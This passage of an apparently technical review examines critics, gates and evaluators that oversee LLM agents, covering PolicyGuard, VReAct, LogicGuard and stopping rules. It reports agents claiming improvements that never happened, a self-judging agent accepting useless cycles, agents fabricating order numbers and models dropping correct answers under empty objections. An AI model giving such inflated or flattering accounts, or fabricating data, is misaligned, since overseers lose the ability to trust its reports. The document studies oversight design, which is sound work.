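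Over 20 training runs, these add-on modules brought no significant benefit. In the run that Xie examined most closely, the confidence signal stayed at about 0.47, even when the agent died. Shifting the signal by 0.5 hardly changed the agent's choices. According to Xie, the modules worked from information the agent already had, so training gave it no incentive to use them.

Xie then moved the modules onto the decision path. Confidence now set how much the agent explored, surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the predictions went directly to the part that chooses actions. In a world whose dangers changed over time, these agents ate 1.08 pieces of food per death, compared with 0.90 for the add-on design. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06).

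Agents without monitoring modules scored 1.03, not significantly worse than 1.08 (*d* = 0.15, *p* = 0.67). A slightly larger network without modules scored 1.18. Moving the modules onto the decision path may therefore have undone some harm from the add-on design, but there is no good evidence that the monitoring itself helped.

The analogy with language models is loose, because they already respond to text and don't need to learn each critic's signal from scratch. However, some language agent designs separate information from control in a similar way. For example, the agent in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) has one module for memory and another that checks every action before it runs.

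### Naming the alternatives

If the actor does respond to text, the wording of the critique is worth some care. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this using a harness called VeriHarness on 50 small text games, each with three rooms and a two-step goal. The actor wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it in the game. If the plan failed, the actor got feedback and tried again, for up to four calls in total. The program alone decided whether to accept a plan, so only the text of the feedback differed between conditions.

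| Feedback after a failed plan | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (of 50) | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus valid alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The fullest feedback beat the bare error message by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 42 for Llama. Nearly all the gain came from the list of commands the game would have accepted at that point. The agents solved almost the same number of games whether the feedback came as prose or as labelled fields, though they needed somewhat fewer calls with labelled fields.

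In one game, the actor planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command failed. The bare message reported only that the command was not admissible. The full version also listed twelve commands that would have worked, including the exact wording for taking the spork from the chest. The actor left out opening the chest in its next plan and won the game.

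More attempts did not make up for poorer feedback. On a subset of 15 games, neither model solved more games with the bare error message when the limit was raised from four calls to eight.

Ray and Goyal describe the gain as better repair. It probably came less from the actor accepting critiques more readily than from its being better able to act on them. An actor that accepts that its command was invalid may still be unable to identify a valid one. When the goal is only two steps away, a list of twelve valid commands also comes close to giving the answer. Both models are small and old, and most programs that check an agent's work can't list the acceptable moves.

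Where critics can name an allowed alternative, doing so takes little extra work. If an agent proposes a refund for a booking that doesn't qualify, the critique could name the steps that the policy still allows, such as explaining the refusal to the customer, as well as reporting that the booking doesn't qualify.

### Giving way to a mistaken challenge

An actor that follows every critique will also follow the wrong ones. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with a phrase such as the one in the title. The models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" reduced accuracy almost three times as much as "Are you absolutely certain about that?", though neither phrase contains any evidence.

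When challenged, all ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

Later models show the same weakness. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models, the newest from 2025, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then told each model that the opposite of its answer was true. The models dropped a correct judgement in 13 to 27.5 percent of trials. Jittham reports an average accuracy loss of 6.3 points, but on average 19.4 percent of judgements went from right to wrong and 6.1 percent from wrong to right, which implies a loss of about 13 points. Both figures are losses, so the harm is probably real, though its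 size is unclear.

A challenge with no content can also improve a model's accuracy if the model has enough tokens to reason before it answers again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and objected to every answer. When Qwen3-4B could use only 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers on a test of general knowledge and abandoned 8.4 percent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent and abandoned 13.6 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the models had up to 200 tokens but typically replied in about 36 words, so they may have reconsidered little.

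*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result, in which empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not correct wrong answers. The difference may be because its questions had short factual answers. A model can find a mistake in its reasoning by thinking further, but it can't recall a name or date it never learned.

Lee also gives a simple rule for when challenging every answer pays off. Let *a* be the actor's accuracy before the challenge, *r* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and *v* the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

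(1 − a)r − av

which is positive only if *a* is below r/(r + v). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point was 0.76, and its accuracy was 0.66, so it gained. A more accurate actor with the same habits would lose. At *a* = 0.95, the change would be 0.05 × 0.432 − 0.95 × 0.136, a loss of almost 11 points.

A critic improves these odds if it is more likely to challenge wrong answers than right ones. If it challenged 90 percent of that actor's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, and the actor responded to each challenge as before, the loss would become a gain of about 0.7 points. An actor should therefore usually defer only if its critic is rarely wrong.

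It is hard to make an actor less deferential without also making it reject correct critiques. When Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B so that it never abandoned a right answer, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. The test allowed no reasoning before the final answer, so a method that works on longer replies might do better. When replies were short, telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

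The habit of dropping an answer because the user objected seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The habit was largely absent before assistant training and present in every version after it. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

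That result complicates the advice to name alternatives. In VeriHarness, the alternatives came from the game, so they were always valid. A language-model critic can just as easily name a wrong alternative, and the actor may adopt it even if its original answer was right and had high confidence.

The same model can be too reluctant to change its answer and also too easily swayed by criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model along with its stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. But the models also gave opposing advice much more weight, relative to supporting advice, than its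 stated accuracy justified.

Hiding the actor's earlier answer may therefore make the actor less likely to repeat a mistake, but also less likely to keep a right answer. It can also remove useful material. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success on a medical benchmark fell by 14.4 points, though coding results hardly changed.

Most of these tests use single questions, where a wrongly changed answer affects only that question. In an agent loop, later steps build on the change. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Uncertainty to Action* that inserting feedback at random points lowered the average score of runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

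The actor's replies and written reasoning do not reliably show whether it has yielded to a critique. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B began 80 percent of its replies on the general-knowledge test with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its correct answers. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the reverse in reasoning models, where the written reasoning stayed correct through all eight turns of repeated pressure while the final answer changed to a wrong one. To measure whether an actor follows critiques, a developer therefore has to compare its actions before and after each critique.

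## Blocking an action before it runs

A gate works even on an actor that ignores every critique, because the harness holds the proposed action until a check has passed it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, built such a gate for τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, using a language model as the check. On the gold member's refund, it would work like this:

1. She confirms the cancellation, and the actor outputs a call to the cancellation tool.
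2. The harness holds the call because it would change the database. Lookups go through unchecked.
3. The harness sends a second model the pending call, the airline's policy, a checklist for the cancellation tool and the whole conversation, including the results of earlier lookups.
4. The second model marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. The customer booked an economy seat three days ago without insurance, and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight. The model therefore returns "block", with a message of up to three sentences about what is wrong and what to do next.
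5. The harness discards the call and passes the message to the actor as an error. The booking stays as it was.
6. The actor tries again. It may explain the refusal to the customer, or propose another call, which the harness checks in the same way.

If the second model had returned "pass" at step 4, the harness would have run the cancellation. The gate also covers the tool that sends travel certificates, so the actor couldn't send the customer one as consolation unless the second model approved it. But the gate doesn't cover what the actor tells the customer, so the actor could still promise her a refund that the gate then blocks.

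### Enforcing the verdict

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions for a check on an agent. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the work. The controller, meaning the harness code, must enforce the verdict rather than return it as advice. Each check must cover one level of the task, such as a single step or the final answer, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Retries must be limited, and when they run out, the agent must decline to answer and name the level that failed.

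Enforcement gives the critic control authority. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), a security study, kept the auditor fixed and changed only whether its flag stopped the run. Stopping flagged runs cut the attack success rate from 48.3 to 10.8 percent.

A gate can be a program or a model. (Afoud and Wu reserve the word "gate" for programs and call a model in this position a judge.) A program takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, but it passes any error that its author didn't write a rule for. A model can judge questions that no simple rule settles, such as whether the evidence supports an answer, but every check requires a model call. VReAct runs its program rules first, and the model judges only what passes them.

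Afoud and Wu tried this in a pilot of 47 runs, in which a small Llama model answered questions that needed several lookups. Most of the checks applied to plans and finished answers, not to single actions. Program rules issued 24 rejections, eight of which led to a corrected output, and model judges issued three, one of which led to a correction. In that case, the judge caught a placeholder where an answer should have been. All seven program checks on answers had passed it, though three more lines of code would have caught it. Afoud and Wu suggest running a model judge during development and writing program rules for the errors it repeatedly catches.

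The pilot provides weaker evidence on whether checking helps. Agents with program checks and no planner answered eight of ten questions, while agents without checks answered none and mostly repeated the same search until something stopped them. But the ten questions were five questions asked twice, with identical results for the agents with checks. As Afoud and Wu point out, those agents also had a separate feature that stopped them from running the same action twice, which might have prevented the repeated searches without any checking.

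### PolicyGuard on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 50 airline tasks with three agents, each time using the same model as actor and checker. The agent should refuse a request that breaks the rules in 24 tasks and change the database in the other 26. A task counts in the table only if the agent got it right in all four trials. ToolGuard, an earlier system, turns the policy into Python checks that can query the database but can't read the conversation.

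| Agent | Gate | Refusals right (of 24) | Changes right (of 26) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 22 |
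| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 30 |

PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from refusals, and it didn't reduce the number of legitimate changes the agents completed. The gain is statistically significant when the three agents are pooled, though several of the individual results could be chance. Gemini's average success rate in a single trial hardly changed (70 percent without the gate and 69.5 percent with it), but the gate made Gemini more consistent from one trial to the next, which matters for an airline that has to apply its rules to every customer.

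A gate can do harm. ToolGuard stopped Sonnet's one remaining mistake on refusals, but it also cut the number of changes Sonnet reliably completed from 13 to 5.

The benefit nearly disappeared outside the airline tasks. On 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard solved one more task in each set than it did without a gate. A version with the policy text but no checklist lowered the scores, with 62 retail tasks solved instead of 68 and 17 telecom tasks instead of 22.

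Kang and colleagues also tested a version without a separate checker. The harness returned each pending change to GPT-5.4 for review, with the same policy and checklist, and GPT-5.4 decided what to do. It solved 25 airline tasks this way, compared with 23 with no check and 29 with PolicyGuard. This is consistent with a binding verdict helping more than a reminder, but PolicyGuard also moves the judgement into a separate model call, so the four extra tasks can't all be credited to enforcement.

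The checker doesn't have to be as strong as the actor. The total was 26 tasks when the smaller GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4-mini was both actor and checker, PolicyGuard raised its total from 10 tasks to 18, probably because a weaker actor breaks more rules for the checker to catch.

### What the check has to read

Kang and colleagues found 43 separate requirements in the airline's policy, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it cancels a booking, but the call to the cancellation tool looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed.

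They give this a precise form. Let *A* be the pending call, *H* everything that came before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call follows the policy. Suppose a check has to estimate that probability, and its score is the average squared error of its estimates. The best possible check that reads only *A* then has a larger error than the best one that reads both *A* and *H*, and the difference is

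E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

This difference is the average amount by which the right answer varies among identical calls. If half of all cancellation calls follow a "yes" and nothing else matters, then p is 1 for that half and 0 for the rest. The difference is then 0.25, the squared error of a check that always answers "50 percent". A stronger model or more computation can't reduce it, because the call doesn't contain the missing information.

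Kang and colleagues then took the version of the checker without a checklist and removed the conversation from its input, leaving the policy and the tool results. GPT-5.4's success on the 26 tasks that require a change fell from 26 percent of runs to 0 of 104, while its success on refusals rose from 95.8 to 99 percent. A developer who measured only the violations that a gate prevents would therefore have preferred the version that never completed a required change.

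### Dropping actions that cannot work

Some gates need no judgement about policy. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, from September 2026, tested one in ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science tasks. In the baseline agent, a small, fast model proposed actions one at a time, and a slower one, Qwen2.5-7B, planned several actions ahead when the fast one got stuck. The study extended this baseline with a memory of earlier episodes, a module for execution control, or both.

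Execution control has two parts, a program gate and a critic. The gate compares each proposed action with the game's list of currently valid actions, repairs small mismatches in wording, and drops any action that still isn't on the list. The harness calls the critic, again Qwen2.5-7B, only when the agent has stalled, and at most three times per episode. The critic writes a short list of corrective actions, which must also pass the gate.

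| Version | Mean score (of 100) | Tasks completed (%) | Steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.67 | 23.99 | 24.48 |
| With memory | 53.83 | 26.94 | 24.03 |
| With execution control | 64.33 | 41.33 | 19.76 |
| With both | 64.62 | 43.17 | 19.33 |

Execution control accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Memory, which only adds text to the models' prompts, improved results by about two points on its own and by 0.3 points when added to execution control.

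The gate probably accounts for most of the result. In the version with execution control alone, it dropped about 20 actions per episode, mostly because they weren't on the list of valid actions, while the critic ran only 1.35 times. Each episode has a limited number of steps, so every impossible action the gate drops leaves a step for a useful one. The result is therefore better evidence for gates than for critique, although the study never ran the gate without the critic.

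Raising the limit on critic calls from three to six seems to have hurt performance, with the score falling from 64.33 to 52.95, little better than the baseline. The study's explanation is that a critic used too often interrupts work that was going well.

That drop is oddly large. On short tasks, the critic ran an average of 0.67 times per episode under the limit of three, so at most 22 percent of those episodes can have reached the limit (if the logged calls are the ones that count toward it). Raising the limit should not affect the other episodes, so the fall in the average short-task score from 81.5 to 62.7 would mean that the affected episodes lost about 84 points each out of 100. Variation between runs probably explains part of the drop.

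The gate also had a complete list of the actions that will work, an advantage few agents have outside a game. A valid action can still be bad. Execution control lowered the score on six of the 30 tasks, in one case from 26.1 to 10.8.

### Rules learned from failed attempts

Where no such list exists, someone has to write the rules. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) gives this job to a critic, which reads a finished trajectory, looks for actions that failed or wasted time, and writes rules against them. During the next attempt, a program blocks any proposed action that the rules forbid, and the actor has to choose another.

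The rules are in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One rule for the video game Minecraft stops the agent from making a second wooden pickaxe:

G(has_wooden_pickaxe ⇒ X(¬craft_wooden_pickaxe))

G means "at every point in time", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". The critic may write a rule only about a situation that occurred in the trajectory, so a developer can trace each rule to the events behind it.

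In Minecraft, an agent with GPT-4.1 as its actor had to mine a diamond. With LogicGuard, its successes rose from four of five runs to all five, the average number of actions it needed fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and the share of actions that failed fell from 23 to 4.5 percent.

On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47 to 72 percent, but the comparison favors the method. Gokhale and colleagues ran the critic only on the tasks the agent had failed, for up to two rounds, to avoid putting too many constraints on attempts that had worked. A bad rule therefore could not undo any of the 47 successes, and the failed tasks got extra attempts. A fair baseline would have given the agent the same number of retries without any rules.

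A learned rule also makes the critic's mistakes last longer, because a mistaken rule blocks the same action on every later attempt, while a mistaken comment affects only one decision. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested each rule before using it. Its agent was a seller that negotiated prices, sometimes with buyers who tried to make it break its rules. After a violation, a model proposed a new rule, and the harness ran the same few negotiations with and without it. The rule was kept only if it blocked at least one violation and did not cause more harmless steps to be blocked.

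Only three of 26 families of proposed rules passed the tests. With no learned rules, the seller committed a violation in 57 percent of its negotiations with difficult buyers. The three rules that passed cut this to 31.1 percent, and a set with one rule from each of the 26 families cut it to 28.9 percent. The larger set also blocked harmless steps in 13.3 percent of negotiations with ordinary buyers, while the smaller set blocked none. The 23 rules that failed the tests therefore reduced violations only slightly and caused considerable disruption, though the sample is so small that the difference in false blocks could be due to chance.

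### False blocks and deadlock

False blocks add up over a long task. Let *f* be the share of right actions that a gate blocks, and *n* the number of right actions that the gate checks in one trajectory. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.05, this is 64 percent for a gate that checks 20 actions and 14 percent for one that checks three. That is a good reason to check only actions that change something, as PolicyGuard does.

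Some false blocks come from rules that are stricter than the policy they enforce. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard's model-written checklists with the airline's policy and found that five of the 48 items were at least partly stricter. The checklists also allowed some customers three free bags, where the policy allows them four. PolicyGuard normally treats the checklist as a guide and the policy as the authority. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text and made every unmet item block the call, the share of blocked calls rose from 44 to 60 percent. On tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 29 percent of runs, down from 44 percent.

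A false block does little damage if the actor can answer the objection. A deadlock, where nothing the actor could propose would pass, is worse. In the VReAct pilot, a model judged the agent's plan before any step ran, and it rejected all five plans. It usually objected that the plan didn't guarantee that two things were the same, such as the person found in one step and the person needed in the next. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan couldn't help.

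The harness needs some way out, and each option gives up something:

- VReAct's design is to stop and report which check failed. This keeps the gate's authority but leaves the task undone. (For rejected plans, the pilot made an exception and let the agent continue without a plan.)
- LogicGuard deletes a rule that has blocked the actor more than a set number of times. That is sensible for a rule about spare pickaxes. For the refund rule, it would mean that an actor could get its way by asking often enough.
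- In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the harness runs the actor's latest proposal after three rejections in a row, so the gate only delays a determined actor.

The last of these affected few runs. Only 28 reached three rejections in a row, and just one of those went on to succeed. The checker returned the same reason all three times, so a higher retry limit would probably have changed nothing.

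### The verifier tax

A correct block can still leave a task unfinished, because it removes the wrong action without supplying a right one. Sah and colleagues studied this on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They tested each model in three setups: with no gate, with a planner and a gate that applied general rules of good practice, and with a planner and a gate that also had the benchmark's policy rules. The same model planned, acted and checked.

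Sah and colleagues report that the gate intercepted up to 94 percent of the actions that broke a rule, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. They call the burden of this kind of checking the "verifier tax", and part of it is higher token use. Agents with gates used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without.

It is tempting to conclude that the gate stopped the agents from finishing their work, but the results don't show that:

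| Model and tasks | Success, no gate (%) | Success, policy gate (%) | Success without a violation, no gate (%) | Success without a violation, policy gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The gate hardly changed overall success, and success without a violation was already close to zero before it was added. The agents did poorly whether or not the gate blocked an action, and a block seemed to lower their success rate only slightly. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for runs with neither.

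The 94 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where nearly every success with the policy gate still involved a violation. Usually the agent had made up a customer or order number, and the gate evidently let many of these through. A program could check that every customer or order number the agent uses appears earlier in the conversation or in a tool result. Sah and colleagues propose this check but didn't test it.

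In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call the verifier tax the most consequential finding about enforcement, but they give the evidence for it their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one unreplicated study. They hypothesize that a block puts a model in a situation that was rare in its training, so its mistakes multiply from there. The small gap between 18.7 and 21.3 percent gives this hypothesis little support.

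Shi and colleagues provide better evidence that blocking alone leaves work undone. They ran their seller through 50 negotiations with difficult buyers, this time with fixed rules, such as a minimum price. Without control, 6 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal with no violation. When the harness only blocked forbidden offers, there were no violations and 60 percent ended in a valid deal. When it also replaced each forbidden offer with a permitted one, such as the minimum price, there were again no violations, and valid deals rose to 94 percent. The average negotiation also shortened from 8.5 rounds to 3.1.

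The actor can sometimes supply the alternative itself. In another set of runs with the same buyers, Shi and colleagues compared their system with ToolGuard and gave the actor one chance to revise each offer that ToolGuard rejected. ToolGuard reached a valid deal in 92 percent of negotiations and their system in 88 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ToolGuard probably did so much better here than on the airline tasks because a program can compare an offer with a minimum price without reading the conversation, and the actor can fix a rejected offer just by raising the price.

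## Deciding when work is accepted and when the loop ends

An agent that redesigns a web page may make hundreds of permissible edits and still leave the page worse than before. Checking actions one at a time won't catch this. The harness can instead let the actor work freely but give a critic control authority over the outcome. The critic judges the result, and its verdict determines which version the harness keeps and whether the loop continues, so the actor can't declare its own work finished.

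### From candidate to accepted version

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent the sign-up pages of a web app and the task of getting more people to sign up. Each cycle had five steps:

1. The agent edits the last accepted version of the pages. The edited version is the candidate.
2. An evaluator compares the candidate with the accepted version.
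3. If the evaluator accepts the candidate, the harness puts it live as the new accepted version.
4. If the evaluator rejects it, the harness discards the candidate and restores the old version.
5. The agent reads the verdict at the start of its next attempt. After six cycles, the loop ends.

Let s_t be the accepted version at the start of cycle *t* and c_t the candidate. Then

s_{t+1} = c_t if the evaluator accepts, and s_t otherwise.

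If the evaluator accepts only real improvements, the accepted version never gets worse, however bad the candidates are. An evaluator that accepts everything always makes the latest candidate the accepted version.

In one run of the second kind, the agent removed two steps from the sign-up process, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 47. A new headline and a clear prompt to sign up raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. Sign-ups then fell to 98 when the agent added praise from users above the prompt, to 97 when it added an email field, and to 91 when it added a named testimonial. The agent claimed an improvement every time. An evaluator that counted sign-ups would have kept the version that got 104.

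Long tasks run over several sessions, and each session starts without the previous one's context, so the harness has to pass the verdict to the next session. Park and Choi describe a real consumer website where an external evaluator writes each rejection to a file that the next session must read first. Before that, the site's agent judged its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new analytical angle. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated over about six weeks, while sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Once the external evaluator began checking those figures, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This was a single site with no comparison, so Park and Choi use it only as motivation for their experiment.

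### One agent, three evaluators

The experiment changed only the evaluator and kept the agent, its tools and its task the same. The first evaluator relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts. It was told to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier. The third accepted a candidate only if measured sign-ups rose.

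The sign-ups came from a program that simulated users. It calculated each user's chance of signing up from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear prompt, how large they were, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. The simulated users stayed the same throughout a run, so luck couldn't make a bad change look good. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach, and Park and Choi tested this barrier before every run.

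Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles each. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Park and Choi report. The sign-up figures are averages over the three runs, and the starting average was 33.3.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
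| Strong judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 percent of them. Its reports therefore couldn't help decide which changes to keep. The third evaluator was always right by definition, because it used the same measurement that defined an improvement.

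The strong judge did only a little better than the agent's own report. Of the changes it accepted, 44 percent reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. With so few cycles, its slight preference for good changes could be due to chance. Its reasons seemed sensible. It accepted a restyled opening section with a list of benefits as a clean change, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

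The judge could determine page size from the files, but not how much it mattered to the simulated users. Park and Choi made attractive additions harmful in the simulator, which arguably built in the judge's failure. They reply that real users are also hard to predict, citing reports that about two-thirds of ideas that experts find plausible fail to improve the measured result in online experiments. That makes the direction of the result credible, but the 44 percent figure depends on the weights they chose for the four features.

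The judge was arguably right in one of the cases counted as its mistakes. It rejected the removal of an email verification step because the extra sign-ups would be unverified, and the simulator counted this as a lost improvement of 7. An airline would make the same kind of error if it measured its refund agent by customer satisfaction alone, since every forbidden refund would count as a success.

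The study is a small pilot with one agent, one judge and simulated users. Its main measure counts accepted changes that had no effect or did harm, whereas the registered plan counted only those with exactly zero effect. Under the registered definition, all three evaluators score zero, because every unhelpful change that the first two accepted did harm. The broader definition is more sensible, but switching to it makes the study exploratory.

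### The verdict without the numbers

An evaluator with measurements can help as a gate, because its verdict decides which version is kept, and as a source of advice, because its figures may guide the agent towards better candidates. The main experiment mixed these two effects because the agent received the sign-up figures along with the verdict.

Park and Choi therefore ran the third evaluator three more times and told the agent only whether it had accepted the change. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the figures. Both are far above the 76.7 that the agent reached when its own report determined whether a change was accepted, so seeing the figures probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

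An earlier version of the setup also supports this. Its harness left rejected candidates live, so the evaluators could only give feedback. Final sign-ups did not differ clearly between the evaluators.

The separation isn't complete, because a bare rejection also tells the agent something, namely that this edit didn't work. A stricter test would restore the old version without telling the agent. The individual runs also varied a lot, from 92 to 130 with the figures and from 104 to 122 without them, so the figures could still have a moderate effect. (In one passage, Park and Choi write that the agent proposed fewer bad changes under the measuring evaluator. Their results give the same rate, 56 percent, under all three.)

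A change in sign-ups also offers little advice because it doesn't indicate which edit the agent should make next, whereas the rubric-based critiques in the experiments by Yen and colleagues identified the requirement the actor had missed. The result shows that a gate can work without detailed advice, but not that such advice is useless.

### When success shows in the work itself

If the judge failed because it had no access to the users' behaviour, it should succeed on a task where the files contain everything it needs. Park and Choi tested this with a page that had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. A change counted as an improvement if it made the page meet more of these requirements.

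The same judge now accepted every improvement and rejected everything else. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report still accepted everything, including the half that brought no gain. A capable judge was therefore enough when the work itself contained the evidence, but the agent's report was not enough in either task.

However, the two tasks differ in how hard the changes are to judge, as well as in visibility. Most of the unhelpful changes in the second task were harmless extras that the agent added after the page met all five requirements. Even a judge with full information would find it easier to spot those than to predict that a testimonial will put users off.

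A rule that accepts only measured improvements rejects maintenance that leaves the figures unchanged, and it rules out any plan that has to make things worse first. Outside a simulator, measurements are also noisy and often late. A change with no real effect will look like an improvement about half the time, so a simple comparison would accept many useless changes and reject some good ones.

### Overruling the score and reopening a run

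An average score can also hide damage to some of the cases it covers. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of a vegetation model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. A formula that lowers its predictions everywhere fixes those regions but can make predictions worse for the boreal forests of the far north, where fires are common.

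| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal regions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The 0.0007 difference in overall score is within the evaluation's noise, but the boreal loss is large. A separate program, the monitor, sent the evidence to a judge, which rejected the higher-scoring candidate. The judge and the agent were both GPT-5.5, so the better decision didn't come from a stronger critic. A program that rejects any candidate with a large loss in one region would probably have made the same decision.

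The monitor could also send a new instruction to an agent that had written its final report and gone idle, and make it continue. It could do this because it launched the agent and controlled its terminal, and a run counted as finished only when the monitor recorded it as finished. An instruction in the agent's original prompt can't do this, because the agent may ignore it and it has no effect once the agent has stopped.

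In one run, the monitor kept the agent from finishing until it had tried combinations of mechanisms it had skipped. The agent tried them and ended up keeping the original model. In another run, the monitor kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was no better than noise. Blocking the stop clearly led to more searching, but neither case shows that it led to a better result. Srinivasan and Paragiri base their main claim on a single cleanly recorded run, and they don't know how often the monitor would change an outcome.

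### Stopping rules in everyday tools

Coding agents now offer a simpler version of this as an ordinary command. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user writes a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". Whenever the agent ends a turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts:

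- Not yet met: the agent starts another turn, with the model's reason as guidance.
- Met: the harness ends the loop and records a success.
- Impossible: the harness ends the loop and records a failure with the reason.

The harness also ends the loop if the agent spends several turns in a row only answering the evaluator, without using a tool.

The small model runs no commands and opens no files, so it is in the same position as Park and Choi's judge, with less to read. If the agent says the tests pass without having run them, the conversation contains no test result that would expose this. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as the result of a named command. A developer who wants a firmer check can have the harness run a script each time the agent tries to stop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou,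 2026) treats loops that end on a judgement of quality and loops that end on a program's check as separate designs. The same command can produce either, depending on what the user writes.

Even a turn limit can depend on a model's judgment. In Claude Code, the user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit. Hermes, the open-source agent in the wildfire study, has a similar command, described in Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*. Its judge reads only the agent's last response, and the loop also ends when a turn budget runs out.

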